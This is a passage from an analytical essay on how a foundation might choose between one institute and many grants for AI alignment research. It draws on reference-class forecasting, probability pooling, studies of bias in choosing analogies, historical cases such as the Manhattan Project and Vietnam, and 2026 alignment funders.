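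The total also depends on how often people have tried an option. Suppose the foundation knows of ten concentrated programmes with results worth 1 each and two dispersed ones with results worth 2 each, and gives all twelve a similarity of 0.5. Concentration scores 5 and dispersal scores 2, even though the dispersed programmes each did better. Gilboa and Schmeidler also considered a weighted average, which gives 1 for concentration and 2 for dispersal. The average is the better choice here, because governments launch large programmes for reasons that have little to do with how well they work.

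In the basic theory, a case counts only toward the score of the approach that was tried in it. The Manhattan Project therefore adds nothing to the score for twenty independent grants, since nobody tried to build the bomb that way.

### Averaging probabilities

If each reference class gives a probability of success, the foundation can pool these into one. For two classes with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1, linear pooling gives the weighted average *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂. Logarithmic pooling uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It raises the first class's odds to the power *w*₁ and the second's to the power *w*₂, then multiplies the results to get the pooled odds.

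The two methods can give very different answers when a class produces an extreme figure. If two equally weighted classes give 50 per cent and 1 per cent, linear pooling gives 25.5 per cent and logarithmic pooling gives 9 per cent. The difference is larger still when a class gives exactly zero. The blogger taw, for example, gave promises of eternal life a success rate of zero. Under logarithmic pooling, anyone who gives that class any weight must conclude that cryonics cannot work, whereas linear pooling only lowers the forecast in proportion to the weight. A forecaster can avoid this problem by never using zero for a class with a limited number of cases, which is sensible under either method.

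The order of pooling and updating can also matter. Suppose two equally weighted classes give chances of success of 10 and 50 per cent, and a new result is three times as likely if the programme will succeed as if it will fail. If the forecaster pools linearly and then updates, she gets 56 per cent. If she updates each figure first and then pools linearly, she gets 50 per cent. With logarithmic pooling, she gets 50 per cent in either order.

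Neither pooling method accounts for whether two sources have separate evidence. If two experts start from even odds, study entirely different data and each arrive at 70 per cent, their combined evidence supports a probability of about 84 per cent, but both methods give 70. That answer is right if the experts read the same report, so the foundation needs to know where its forecasts came from before it combines them.

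### When none of the classes is right

In the example with the new result, the gap between 56 and 50 per cent arises because only the forecasts were updated. If the weights are the chances that each class is the correct one, the result should change them too. The good news was more likely under the class that gave 50 per cent, so that class's weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.625. Averaging the updated forecasts with the updated weights gives 56 per cent again.

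In Bayesian model averaging, each model (here, each reference class) starts with a weight. The forecaster multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the weight usually goes to one model. The forecaster wants this if one of the models is correct, but it can mislead her badly if none is.

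Suppose one reference class implies that 30 per cent of programmes like the foundation's succeed and another implies that 70 per cent do. The true rate is 50 per cent, because such programmes have something in common with both classes. The foundation starts with equal weights and updates them on 100 such programmes, of which 53 succeeded. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the second class by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. With six more successes than failures, the odds become (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. The second class therefore gets more than 99 per cent of the weight, and the forecast becomes about 70 per cent. If 47 had succeeded, the forecast would have been about 30 per cent. Keeping the equal weights would have given the correct forecast of 50 per cent.

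Kristine Monteith and colleagues described this weakness in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging into Bayesian Model Combination* (2011). Averaging allows for uncertainty about which model is correct but assumes that only one of them is. They instead put the initial weights on combinations of models, such as half of one and half of another, and updated those weights on the evidence. In the example, 53 successes would favour combinations close to an even split. In their tests on sets of machine-learning models, this method outperformed ordinary averaging and two popular methods with less theory behind them. If one model is correct, though, ordinary averaging will usually find it sooner because there are fewer possibilities to consider.

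*Using Bayesian model mixing to open the model space* makes the same criticism for models in physics and treats averaging as a special case of a broader method, which gives each model more weight where it is more accurate. For the foundation, this could mean giving molecular biology more weight early in the research and the Manhattan Project more weight later. But physicists can find out where each model is accurate by comparing it with measurements, and the foundation has no such measurements.

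### Partial pooling

A statistician can also use information from other classes to estimate the success rate of a small one. In a hierarchical model, she assumes that the classes' success rates differ but come from a common distribution. She then moves each class's observed rate towards the overall average, and moves it further if the class is small. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it falls between treating every class separately and treating them all as one.

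Suppose the average success rate across many kinds of research programme is 35 per cent, and the spread of the rates justifies giving this average as much weight as ten extra programmes. The estimate for a class is then (successes + 3.5) / (programmes + 10). A class with 3 successes out of 3 gets 50 per cent instead of 100. One with 6 out of 12 gets 43 per cent, and one with 100 out of 200 gets 49 per cent, almost the same as its own record. The foundation would not have to set a minimum class size.

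Bradley Efron and Carl Morris showed in 1975 how well this can work. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 times at bat to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Moving each average towards the group average cut the total squared error by about 70 per cent. But the method assumes that nobody has a reason to expect a particular member of the group to be above or below the others. Roberto Clemente, already a famous hitter, was batting .400 at that point. The method predicted that he would hit .290 for the rest of the season, and he hit .346.

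Alignment research could be a similar exception, in either direction. Partial pooling also requires enough classes to estimate how much success rates vary among them, and the foundation's advisers have three at most. With three, the answer depends largely on what the statistician assumed about that variation.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a simpler adjustment of this kind in 1979. As Theising and colleagues describe it, the forecaster finds the average for the reference class, makes her own prediction, and then moves it towards the average, moving it further the less accurate such predictions usually are. If a prospective director expects to finish in three years, similar programmes took seven years on average, and the correlation between directors' predictions and results is 0.4, the adjusted forecast is 7 + 0.4 × (3 − 7), or 5.4 years. The calculation assumes that predictions and results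 vary by about the same amount. The method weights the inside view by its track record, where one exists.

### Reference classes for the arrival of AGI

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy combined several reference classes in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) to estimate how likely AGI was by a given year. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who knew only how much effort researchers had put in and that they had not yet succeeded.

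Davidson first needed the chance of success in the first year of research. His reference classes included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians had about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving an open conjecture in any given year. He used these classes to judge which first-year chances were reasonable, without putting them into a formula. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

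He then allowed for the years of failure. If the first-year chance is *f* and *n* years have passed without success, the chance for the next year is 1 / (*n* + 1/*f*). By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed, so with *f* at 1 in 300 the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of success between 2021 and the end of 2036 is then about 4 per cent. It is 9 per cent starting from 1 in 100 and 1.5 per cent starting from 1 in 1,000, so the years of failure narrow the gap between the starting points but do not remove it.

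Davidson also tried counting growth in research effort and computing power instead of calendar years. This raised the estimates, because both were growing quickly. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8 per cent, within a range of 1 to 18 per cent. For part of the analysis, he weighted several versions of the model and updated the weights to reflect the lack of AGI so far, as in Bayesian model averaging.

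Davidson's report improved considerably on the exchange between taw, Hanson and Yudkowsky. Readers who disliked the mathematical conjectures could drop them and see how much the answer changed. In a 2023 review of forecasts about transformative AI, Epoch, a research organisation, rated Davidson's model the best of the outside-view models it considered. But that model gave a median date after 2100, while Cotra's, the inside-view model that Epoch rated highest, gave 2052. So combining several reference classes did not bring the outside view close to the inside view.

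The main limitation, which was deliberate, is that the imagined forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do. In the calendar version, therefore, no advance short of AGI changes the estimate. The estimate could serve as a starting point in 2021, but anyone who used it alone would have had to ignore everything people have learned from AI systems since. The foundation's success rates would have the same limitation if the foundation never revised them using evidence from alignment research itself.

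### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The foundation wants to know how likely its £20 million is to produce a reliable test for deception in AI systems. For both plans, the single institute and the twenty grants, it estimates the chance of success under three assumptions about what the problem is like.

| If the problem is like | Chance if concentrated | Chance if spread |
|---|---|---|
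| The Manhattan Project | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Molecular biology | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neural networks | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.33 |

With equal weights, the twenty grants are slightly better. If the Manhattan Project gets weight *w* and the other two split the rest evenly, the chance of success is 0.15 + 0.45*w* for the institute and 0.4 − 0.2*w* for the grants. These are equal when *w* is about 0.38.

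| Weight on the Manhattan Project | Institute | Twenty grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The foundation should report the flip point of 0.38 and the assumptions behind it, rather than announcing that the grants win by 0.33 to 0.30. That lead depends on equal weights, which nobody has justified. The board can use the flip point to see what it would have to believe to prefer the other plan. Equal weighting gives a weight of 0.33, which is so close to the flip point that a small change of mind would reverse the decision.

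The flip point falls to 0.33 if all the remaining weight goes to molecular biology and rises to 0.43 if it all goes to neural networks. Lowering the institute's best-case chance from 0.6 to 0.5 moves the flip point to 0.45. Logarithmic pooling would put it at 0.44, though linear pooling is the right choice here because each weight is the chance that the problem is of a certain kind. Under most of these variations, someone who gives the Manhattan Project a weight of 0.2 should prefer the grants, and someone who gives it 0.6 should prefer the institute. Between about 0.33 and 0.45, neither option is clearly better.

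Averaging the plans in the same way as the probabilities would be a mistake. A weight of 0.5 on the Manhattan Project doesn't mean the foundation should spend half its money on an institute. If a serious institute costs at least £15 million, £10 million might buy an office and a director who can't hire enough researchers. The other £10 million would pay for half as many grants, and the combination could do worse than either plan. A smaller institute alongside ten grants may still be a good idea if both are large enough to work, but the foundation has to treat it as a third plan and estimate its chances separately.

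### What is gained by stating the weights

The advisers can object that weighting only changes what they disagree about, from which history to follow to how much each should count. One gives the Manhattan Project a weight of 0.6, his colleague gives it 0.2, and neither can point to outcomes that would prove the other wrong. The probabilities in the table are no better supported than these weights.

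The objection is largely correct. Weighting cannot create evidence about how closely alignment resembles a past problem, and a decimal point can make a guess look like a measurement. But the advisers sometimes don't need to agree. If he says 0.35 and she says 0.1, both should choose the grants under the foundation's main assumptions, and they can stop arguing about the bomb. If their weights fall on opposite sides of 0.38, they can check whether they disagree about the weights or about the chances of success. He might accept that alignment looks more like molecular biology than the bomb project and still prefer the institute because he thinks a good director would have found the structure of DNA sooner, which is a question historians know something about.

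Stating the weights also makes it easier to see how extra cases change the result. Suppose the first adviser adds the Apollo programme as a fourth class, with the same chances as the Manhattan Project. Equal weights now give large government projects half the total instead of a third, and the institute wins by 0.38 to 0.30, although he has learned nothing new about alignment. In an ordinary argument, a second famous example might well have persuaded the board, but here his colleague can see the change in weight. She can ask him to divide the original third between the two projects unless Apollo adds evidence of its own. The advisers should agree on the list and the weights before they calculate which plan wins.

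The advisers can then ask what evidence would change their weights. If one method for detecting deception kept working on each new generation of models, the second adviser should raise her weight of 0.2 on the Manhattan Project. If the method failed on the next generation and nobody understood why, her colleague should lower his weight on the project.

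## How the choice of analogies can follow the conclusion

The foundation can agree on weights in advance and still go wrong if its advisers start from an unrepresentative list of cases. A case may be on the list because its success made it famous, because it superficially resembles the new problem, or because it supports what somebody already wants. Yudkowsky's complaint that people pick analogies after settling on the answer applies only to the last reason. The other two can mislead even an adviser who has no preference about where the money goes.

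### Famous successes and missing failures

Both advisers know their cases mostly from books, and authors prefer to write about research that worked. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina warn that people who compare AI to the bomb project or Apollo borrow the "implications of success" that come with those projects. They think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal while people disagreed over who should control it. They suggest that people avoid this comparison because it lacks flair.

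Selection on success means picking cases because they succeeded and then using them to explain success. Suppose a historian finds 20 research programmes that met their goals, and 12 of them had a single director. Whether this supports the first adviser depends on how many of the failed programmes also had a single director. If 80 programmes failed, the full results could match any row of this table.

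| Failures that had a single director | Success rate with a single director | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 80 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| 48 of 80 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| 64 of 80 | 12 of 76 (16%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |

The 20 successes are the same in every row. They are evidence for single directors only if single directors were less common among the failures. To find out, the adviser would have to look for programmes like Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build computers for AI. It began in 1982 and ended ten years later without creating the industry its planners had hoped for.

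His colleague's search is harder because a researcher who spends thirty years on an idea that never works may leave almost nothing a historian would think to look for, while a failed national programme leaves archives and disappointed officials.

### Letting a rule choose the cases

Some researchers avoid the problem by including every case that meets a rule, even obscure ones. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They compared these with data from a separate programme in which robots measured how genes respond to thousands of compounds. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data showed an effect in the same direction. The data matched 56 per cent of the claims, compared with about 50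 per cent expected by chance.

Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a clear effect in the robots' data. For each claim they measured how unequally its papers were divided among authors. A community is highly centralised if one investigator co-wrote nearly every paper and most of the others co-wrote only one. The odds of replication for the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralised. So if a claim from the least centralised community had an 80 per cent chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 59 per cent chance.

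Claims were also more likely to replicate when the papers behind them used different methods and drew on different earlier work. When a centralised community had produced all the papers, even a widely supported claim was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. Papers with authors in common agreed 99 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for papers without. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) offers the explanation that scientists may believe they are confirming a result when they are only repeating one another's techniques and assumptions.

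This is better evidence for the second adviser than another famous discovery, because nobody picked the claims to make a point about funding. But "centralised" here means that the same people wrote the papers, whoever paid for them. Twenty grants to a close circle of collaborators would count as centralised, and one director with four separate teams might not. The study also measures whether findings are reliable, not whether a field solves its problem. Danchev and colleagues accept that some large projects, such as the Human Genome Project, need a degree of centralisation, and that people who have worked together before tend to be more productive.

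A stronger test would be to change who dominates a field and observe what happens next. Researchers can't arrange that, but a leading scientist's death in mid-career can cause such a change. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed 3,076 narrow subfields where 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying while still active, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

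After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield and relied on different earlier research. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

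Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their power over funding and journals to keep rivals out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators held influential positions, although some of these differences were too uncertain to rely on.

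For the foundation, this suggests that a famous director could discourage other approaches without rejecting any of them. It is weaker evidence that the field as a whole would be worse off, because the newcomers did not publish more in total. Their extra papers in one subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields organised around a few very large teams.

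A more recent study, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), tracks scientists who published at two leading machine-learning conferences before and after neural networks took over, the change that the second adviser likes to cite. It finds that those who stuck to their earlier work fared worse than those who adapted. Yearly observations fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015 as people left these conferences, so the paper also checks whether their absence could distort the result. Those who left mostly had weak records to begin with, however persistent they had been.

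So researchers who persisted did worse on average, which the story of Hinton and his colleagues leaves out. Their persistence was not necessarily a mistake, because career outcomes over ten years don't show which unpopular ideas will matter after thirty. A similar study of neural network researchers in the 1990s might well have found that they too would have done better to switch.

### Cases that look alike

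Irrelevant details can also influence which comparison people choose. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

In his third study, 42 political science students read about an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country was threatening a small neighbour, and recommended what the United States should do. Some read a version with details that recalled the years of Munich and the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall". Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in "Dean Rusk Hall", named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Those who read the first version recommended more forceful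 intervention, although how refugees travel has no bearing on whether intervention would work.

Later work suggests that the effect is smaller when people know something about the situation. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments with 1,282 people. In two of them, participants read either that harshness towards Germany at Versailles in 1919 had led to the Second World War, or that leniency at Munich in 1938 had. They then read that the United States had been tough or conciliatory in its nuclear talks with Iran, and predicted what Iran would do. Participants who applied the lesson would have predicted a worse outcome when American policy matched the mistake they had read about.

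The average effect across all four experiments was close to zero, at 0.08 standard deviations. Among people who knew relatively little about the current situation, it was 0.24, which is still small. Gilovich used a small sample and an invented crisis that participants knew nothing else about, so his result probably overstates how much an irrelevant detail would influence an informed board.

One of the experiments also showed that the same event can be used to teach opposite lessons. Everyone read about the American air strikes on Al-Qaeda in 1998 and the attacks of September 2001. Some read that the strikes had provoked the attacks, and others that the strikes had prevented something worse. The first group became more pessimistic about a planned Italian intervention against Islamic State. The foundation's advisers have a similar choice with the Manhattan Project, which they can describe as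 a project run by one man or as one that tried four ways of separating uranium.

The bomb project and alignment research look alike because both involve a frightening technology, brilliant scientists and a race between countries. Those similarities don't make a single director more useful, and alignment research lacks the clear tests and well-understood process that do. The second adviser should be just as careful with the neural network analogy. It comes to mind because today's AI systems are neural networks, but a shared subject is no reason to expect the same way of funding research to work.

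### Cases that suit the analyst

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the evidence that people's wishes affect their reasoning. She argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be reasonable. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and believe what they want only if they can find one. But their wishes affect which memories they search and which rules they apply, and they usually don't notice.

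One of her experiments used an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who were not at risk of the disease. If heavy coffee drinkers had good grounds for doubt because they knew more about caffeine, the men among them should have doubted the article too.

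In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that students rated a study as better done and more convincing when it agreed with their view of the death penalty, whichever method it used. They gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters swapped the methods for half of the students.

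Part of this may be sensible, since someone with good reasons for a belief should look harder at a study that contradicts it. The habit becomes a problem when both sides of a dispute keep it up for years, because each grows more confident from the same evidence.

Kunda's point about justification helps explain why it is easy to find historical support for a conclusion one already prefers. Measurements would soon contradict an adviser who wanted to believe that a bridge could carry twice its rated load, but an adviser who wants to believe in funding research through single directors, or through scattered grants, can always find a respectable case in the past eighty years of science. He can do this without being dishonest if he stops looking once he finds a case that supports his view.

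### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

The cynical view goes further and holds that the history has no influence on the decision. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes political actors who invoke lessons to sell policies they are committed to for other reasons. Munich is especially useful for this because, as Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Myth of the Munich Analogy* observes, it lets a leader justify a war in the name of peace. If the foundation's two advisers were doing the same, checking their historical claims would be pointless, since neither would change their mind whatever the check showed.

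Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argued against this view using President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decision to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam. Three comparisons mattered most to Johnson's officials. At Munich, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and faced a larger war a year later. In Korea, American intervention had saved the South from a communist invasion. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated a French garrison, and France gave up the war.

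Khong thinks officials used these analogies to work out what kind of situation they faced, how much was at stake and what they might do about it. He thinks the analogies also helped them judge whether each option would succeed, whether it was morally right and what could go wrong.

His argument is strongest where it explains why Johnson chose the option he did. In July 1965 Johnson described five options: bombing on a massive scale, leaving, carrying on as before, calling up the reserves and putting the country on a war footing, or quietly giving his commanders the troops they wanted. He chose the last. Munich gives a reason to fight but no reason to prefer one way of fighting to another, while Korea gives both. China entered the Korean War in late 1950, as American-led forces approached its border, and drove them back. Someone with Korea in mind would therefore want to fight for South Vietnam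 without doing anything that might bring China in again.

Khong also relied on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, which show that officials used the same comparisons in private, where they had no public to persuade. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed the war and explained in a long 1964 memorandum why South Vietnam was not another Korea. Other officials drafted a reply to the comparison with France. They probably would not have written these rebuttals if everyone had seen the analogies only as material for speeches.

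The evidence is not conclusive. Officials try to persuade one another in private too, and Johnson had another reason to avoid a dramatic escalation, since he feared Congress would cut his domestic programme to pay for it. Khong's case is still better than the cynic's, because the cynic has to explain why the analogies fit the details of the decision as well as its general direction. But Khong's case does not settle whether some officials were drawn to the Korean analogy because they already wanted to fight.

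Korea was also a poor guide to Vietnam. Both countries had a communist north and an anti-communist south, but American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that outside communist powers directed the war in Korea, while the war in Vietnam had local roots. If that is right, officials could have drawn a sound lesson from Korea and still been wrong to apply it to Vietnam. In Khong's account, policymakers often misuse analogies in this way, even when they sincerely believe them.

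### What might keep the choice honest

Ball's memorandum was close to what Richard Neustadt and Ernest May later recommended in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advised officials to separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. Officials would then list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs, before asking what to do.

One of Neustadt and May's examples was the American swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A list of differences would at least have prompted officials to ask how likely another 1918 was. Neustadt and May supported their method with case histories like this one and did not test it in a trial. Ball's experience shows the method's limits, since he set out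 the differences clearly and still lost the argument. The lists may work better if each adviser has to write the differences for the case they favour.

A firmer safeguard is to fix the criteria before looking up any cases. The foundation would write down which programmes to include, what counts as a single director and what counts as success, and then accept whatever the search turned up. Medical researchers similarly register the main outcome of a trial in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Treatments had also improved by then, which makes a further benefit harder to show, but the drop is so steep that freedom to choose the outcome probably explains much of it.

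Setting criteria in advance works less well for historical cases, because the advisers already know how the famous programmes ended. An adviser could propose a minimum budget that happens to include Apollo and exclude most small failures. Somebody with no part in the dispute should therefore write the criteria, or at least choose between the advisers' versions without seeing which cases each one includes.

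Knowing what the foundation hopes to find may also affect how someone judges what happened in each case, such as whether Weaver "directed" molecular biology. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) examined 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. Those who knew exaggerated the benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 per cent on average. The foundation could give one group of coders a description of how each programme was organised, with names and results removed, and have another group judge the results. Historians would still recognise the Manhattan Project, but this should work for most of the programmes on a long list.

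Even honest people can define the reference class in many ways. Suppose the advisers see two reasonable starting years, two minimum budgets, two meanings of "single director" and three meanings of "success". That makes 24 possible reference classes. If single directors made no difference and the classes were unrelated, someone who tried all 24 would have a 71 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of finding at least one result significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The classes overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

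A specification curve deals with this by reporting the results under every defensible definition, sorted by size. Suppose single directors did better in 19 of the 24 classes, and all five exceptions used the definition of success that counts useful by-products. The advisers would then know that they disagree about what success means. The 19 classes would not be separate pieces of evidence, since most of the same programmes appear in all of them. The curve differs from the flip point, which tests the weights on cases already on the list.

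Researchers have begun to use AI to run such checks on a large scale. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), language-model agents reproduced 579 findings, mostly from medical papers, and then tried other reasonable analyses. They flagged 55 of the findings (9.5 per cent) because the change in analysis had a major effect. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) looks at finance papers that reuse the same natural experiments, such as a change in the law that affected some firms and not others. Claims held up better when fewer earlier papers had used the same event. The same might be true of lessons drawn from the Manhattan Project, with the latest holding up less well than earlier ones.

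These methods need data that both sides accept. One way to get such data is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the study together and say beforehand which results would count against them. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did this in 1988, with Edwin Locke as mediator, after getting opposite results on whether people work harder for goals they have helped to set. They found that most of the difference arose because Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them.

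Larger disagreements may be harder to resolve. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and some of whom doubted it. The concerned group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. They worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about a twentieth. The foundation's advisers disagree less than these groups did and could probably agree on a list of programmes to count, but they should not expect the count to make them agree about alignment.

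Training individuals may help a little. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave 290 graduate students one session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Some had the session before working on a business case and others afterwards, and nobody told them the two were connected. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their first impression. However, a business case with a known better answer is an easier test than choosing between historical analogies, and the foundation could train both advisers and still receive two one-sided lists.

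### Who gains from which history

People who would run or supply a large research programme have an interest in the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina mention two who have made it for AI research: Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Ron Brachman, who had directed a programme on cognitive systems at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Governments may like the comparison because a project of that kind would put them in charge, and companies with large computing facilities may expect a central programme to need them.

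People who favour spreading the money have interests too. University researchers and small organisations are more likely to get one of twenty grants than to be chosen to run the only institute. Scientists who value their independence dislike plans, as Weaver discovered in 1934. AE Studio recommends neglected approaches to alignment and also works on some of them. The foundation's staff may also have a preference, since a single institute means less paperwork, while twenty grants mean more decisions but no single failure to answer for.

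An adviser's interest in the conclusion doesn't refute their analogy. Groves did build plants for several methods at once, and CIFAR did support neural networks when few others would, regardless of who cites these cases or what they hope to gain. If the foundation dismissed every argument made by someone with an interest, it would have to dismiss nearly all of them, because almost everyone who knows the field well enough to advise the foundation also hopes to work in the field.

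An adviser's interest affects what the foundation can learn from his choice of case. If the first adviser would have cited the Manhattan Project whatever the rest of the record looked like, the foundation can't infer from his choice how other centralised programmes turned out. It could learn much more if he had favoured an institute and then reported that most of them failed. The board therefore has little to gain from asking either adviser about their motives, and would learn more by asking which other programmes they looked up and why they left them out.

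## What a funder of alignment research can do when the cases still disagree

Even if the foundation fixes its list of cases in advance and has an outsider write the criteria, two honest advisers can still weigh the Manhattan Project differently, and the foundation must still spend the £20 million. Other people's arguments from history help less than the board might hope, because most writers who compare AI with the bomb or with Apollo are arguing about who should build powerful AI, and the foundation will not be building any.

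### Building AI and aligning it

Samuel Hammond's 2023 proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation covers both building AI and alignment research. He wanted the US government to train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that officials would learn what such models can do years before anyone sold them. He chose the Manhattan Project as his comparison because its leaders tried to master a dangerous technology instead of slowing it down. That comparison supports putting AI development under one authority. Hammond proposed less centralization for alignment research. Companies would have to collaborate on it, but the government could pay for it through competitions or separate research organisations, and existing alignment groups would help set the priorities.

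*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a 2022 post by Chris van Merwijk, is also mainly about building AI. He imagines that leading scientists take the danger seriously only when AGI is months or a few years away, then join a project costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to build a safe version. He does not claim that this is likely or desirable. He thought the project would fail if it started with what was known in 2022, because scientists had no shared understanding of the problem, and he doubted that even 40 well-funded leading researchers could solve it in a few years. Earlier research would have to narrow down the possible routes. So someone who takes the wartime model seriously may still want varied research now and concentration later.

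In November 2024 a US government commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred Apollo as the model. They feared that secrecy and military control would erode public trust in AI, and that the United States might lose the resulting race with China. Their programme would be public and civilian, and would fund alternative technical approaches in case the current ones are not the best. The foundation's first adviser cited Apollo because it put people under one plan, while Chessen and Martell cite it for its openness.

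Davidson and Hadshar compared one Western AGI project with several and concluded that it is very unclear which would be better. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give a few people too much power. That concern hardly applies to an institute with forty researchers and no powerful model of its own, so a person could consistently oppose a single AGI project and favour a single alignment institute. But their point that rival companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems does carry over, because rival alignment teams have a similar reason to check each other's methods.

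OpenAI has argued for pluralism in alignment research. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains OpenAI's £5.6 million grant to the Alignment Project partly by the need for "uncorrelated" work, since nobody knows which approaches will last as AI improves. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company also wanted to fund work that would still be useful if today's leading methods failed on larger systems. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, offices and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin to counter the centralisation of computing, talent and decisions in AI. That worry is closer to Davidson and Hadshar's than to OpenAI's, because it is partly about who holds power over AI.

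### Who is paying in 2026

The largest recent grant went to one organisation, Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to it in July. Coefficient's chief executive called this the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). In February the UK government promised a second round of Alignment Project grants for the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

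Resolution concentrates money and people but not the technical approach. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several lines of research, including debate, the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and game theory. A few research directors will have substantial freedom over their areas and will report to Geoffrey Irving, previously the UK institute's chief scientist. This structure is close to the institute with four teams. Irving and his colleagues want the teams together because their partial successes may complement each other. For example, debate might be safe in theory, but only if training can reach the safe way of debating. People who study learning could find out whether it can. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were three years away, separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only six times.

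There are fewer independent judgements than funders. The Alignment Project has 16 backers, among them CIFAR, which once supported neural networks against expert opinion, but it has one selection process. OpenAI said its grant would not influence that process. This protects the process from OpenAI, but it also means the extra money brought no second opinion. The UK AI Security Institute judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team. None of these criteria covers whether several good applications depend on the same assumption. Resolution's staff includes members of the team that ran the fund. Few people have the experience to do this work, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but an idea this group dislikes has fewer possible sources of funding than the list of backers suggests.

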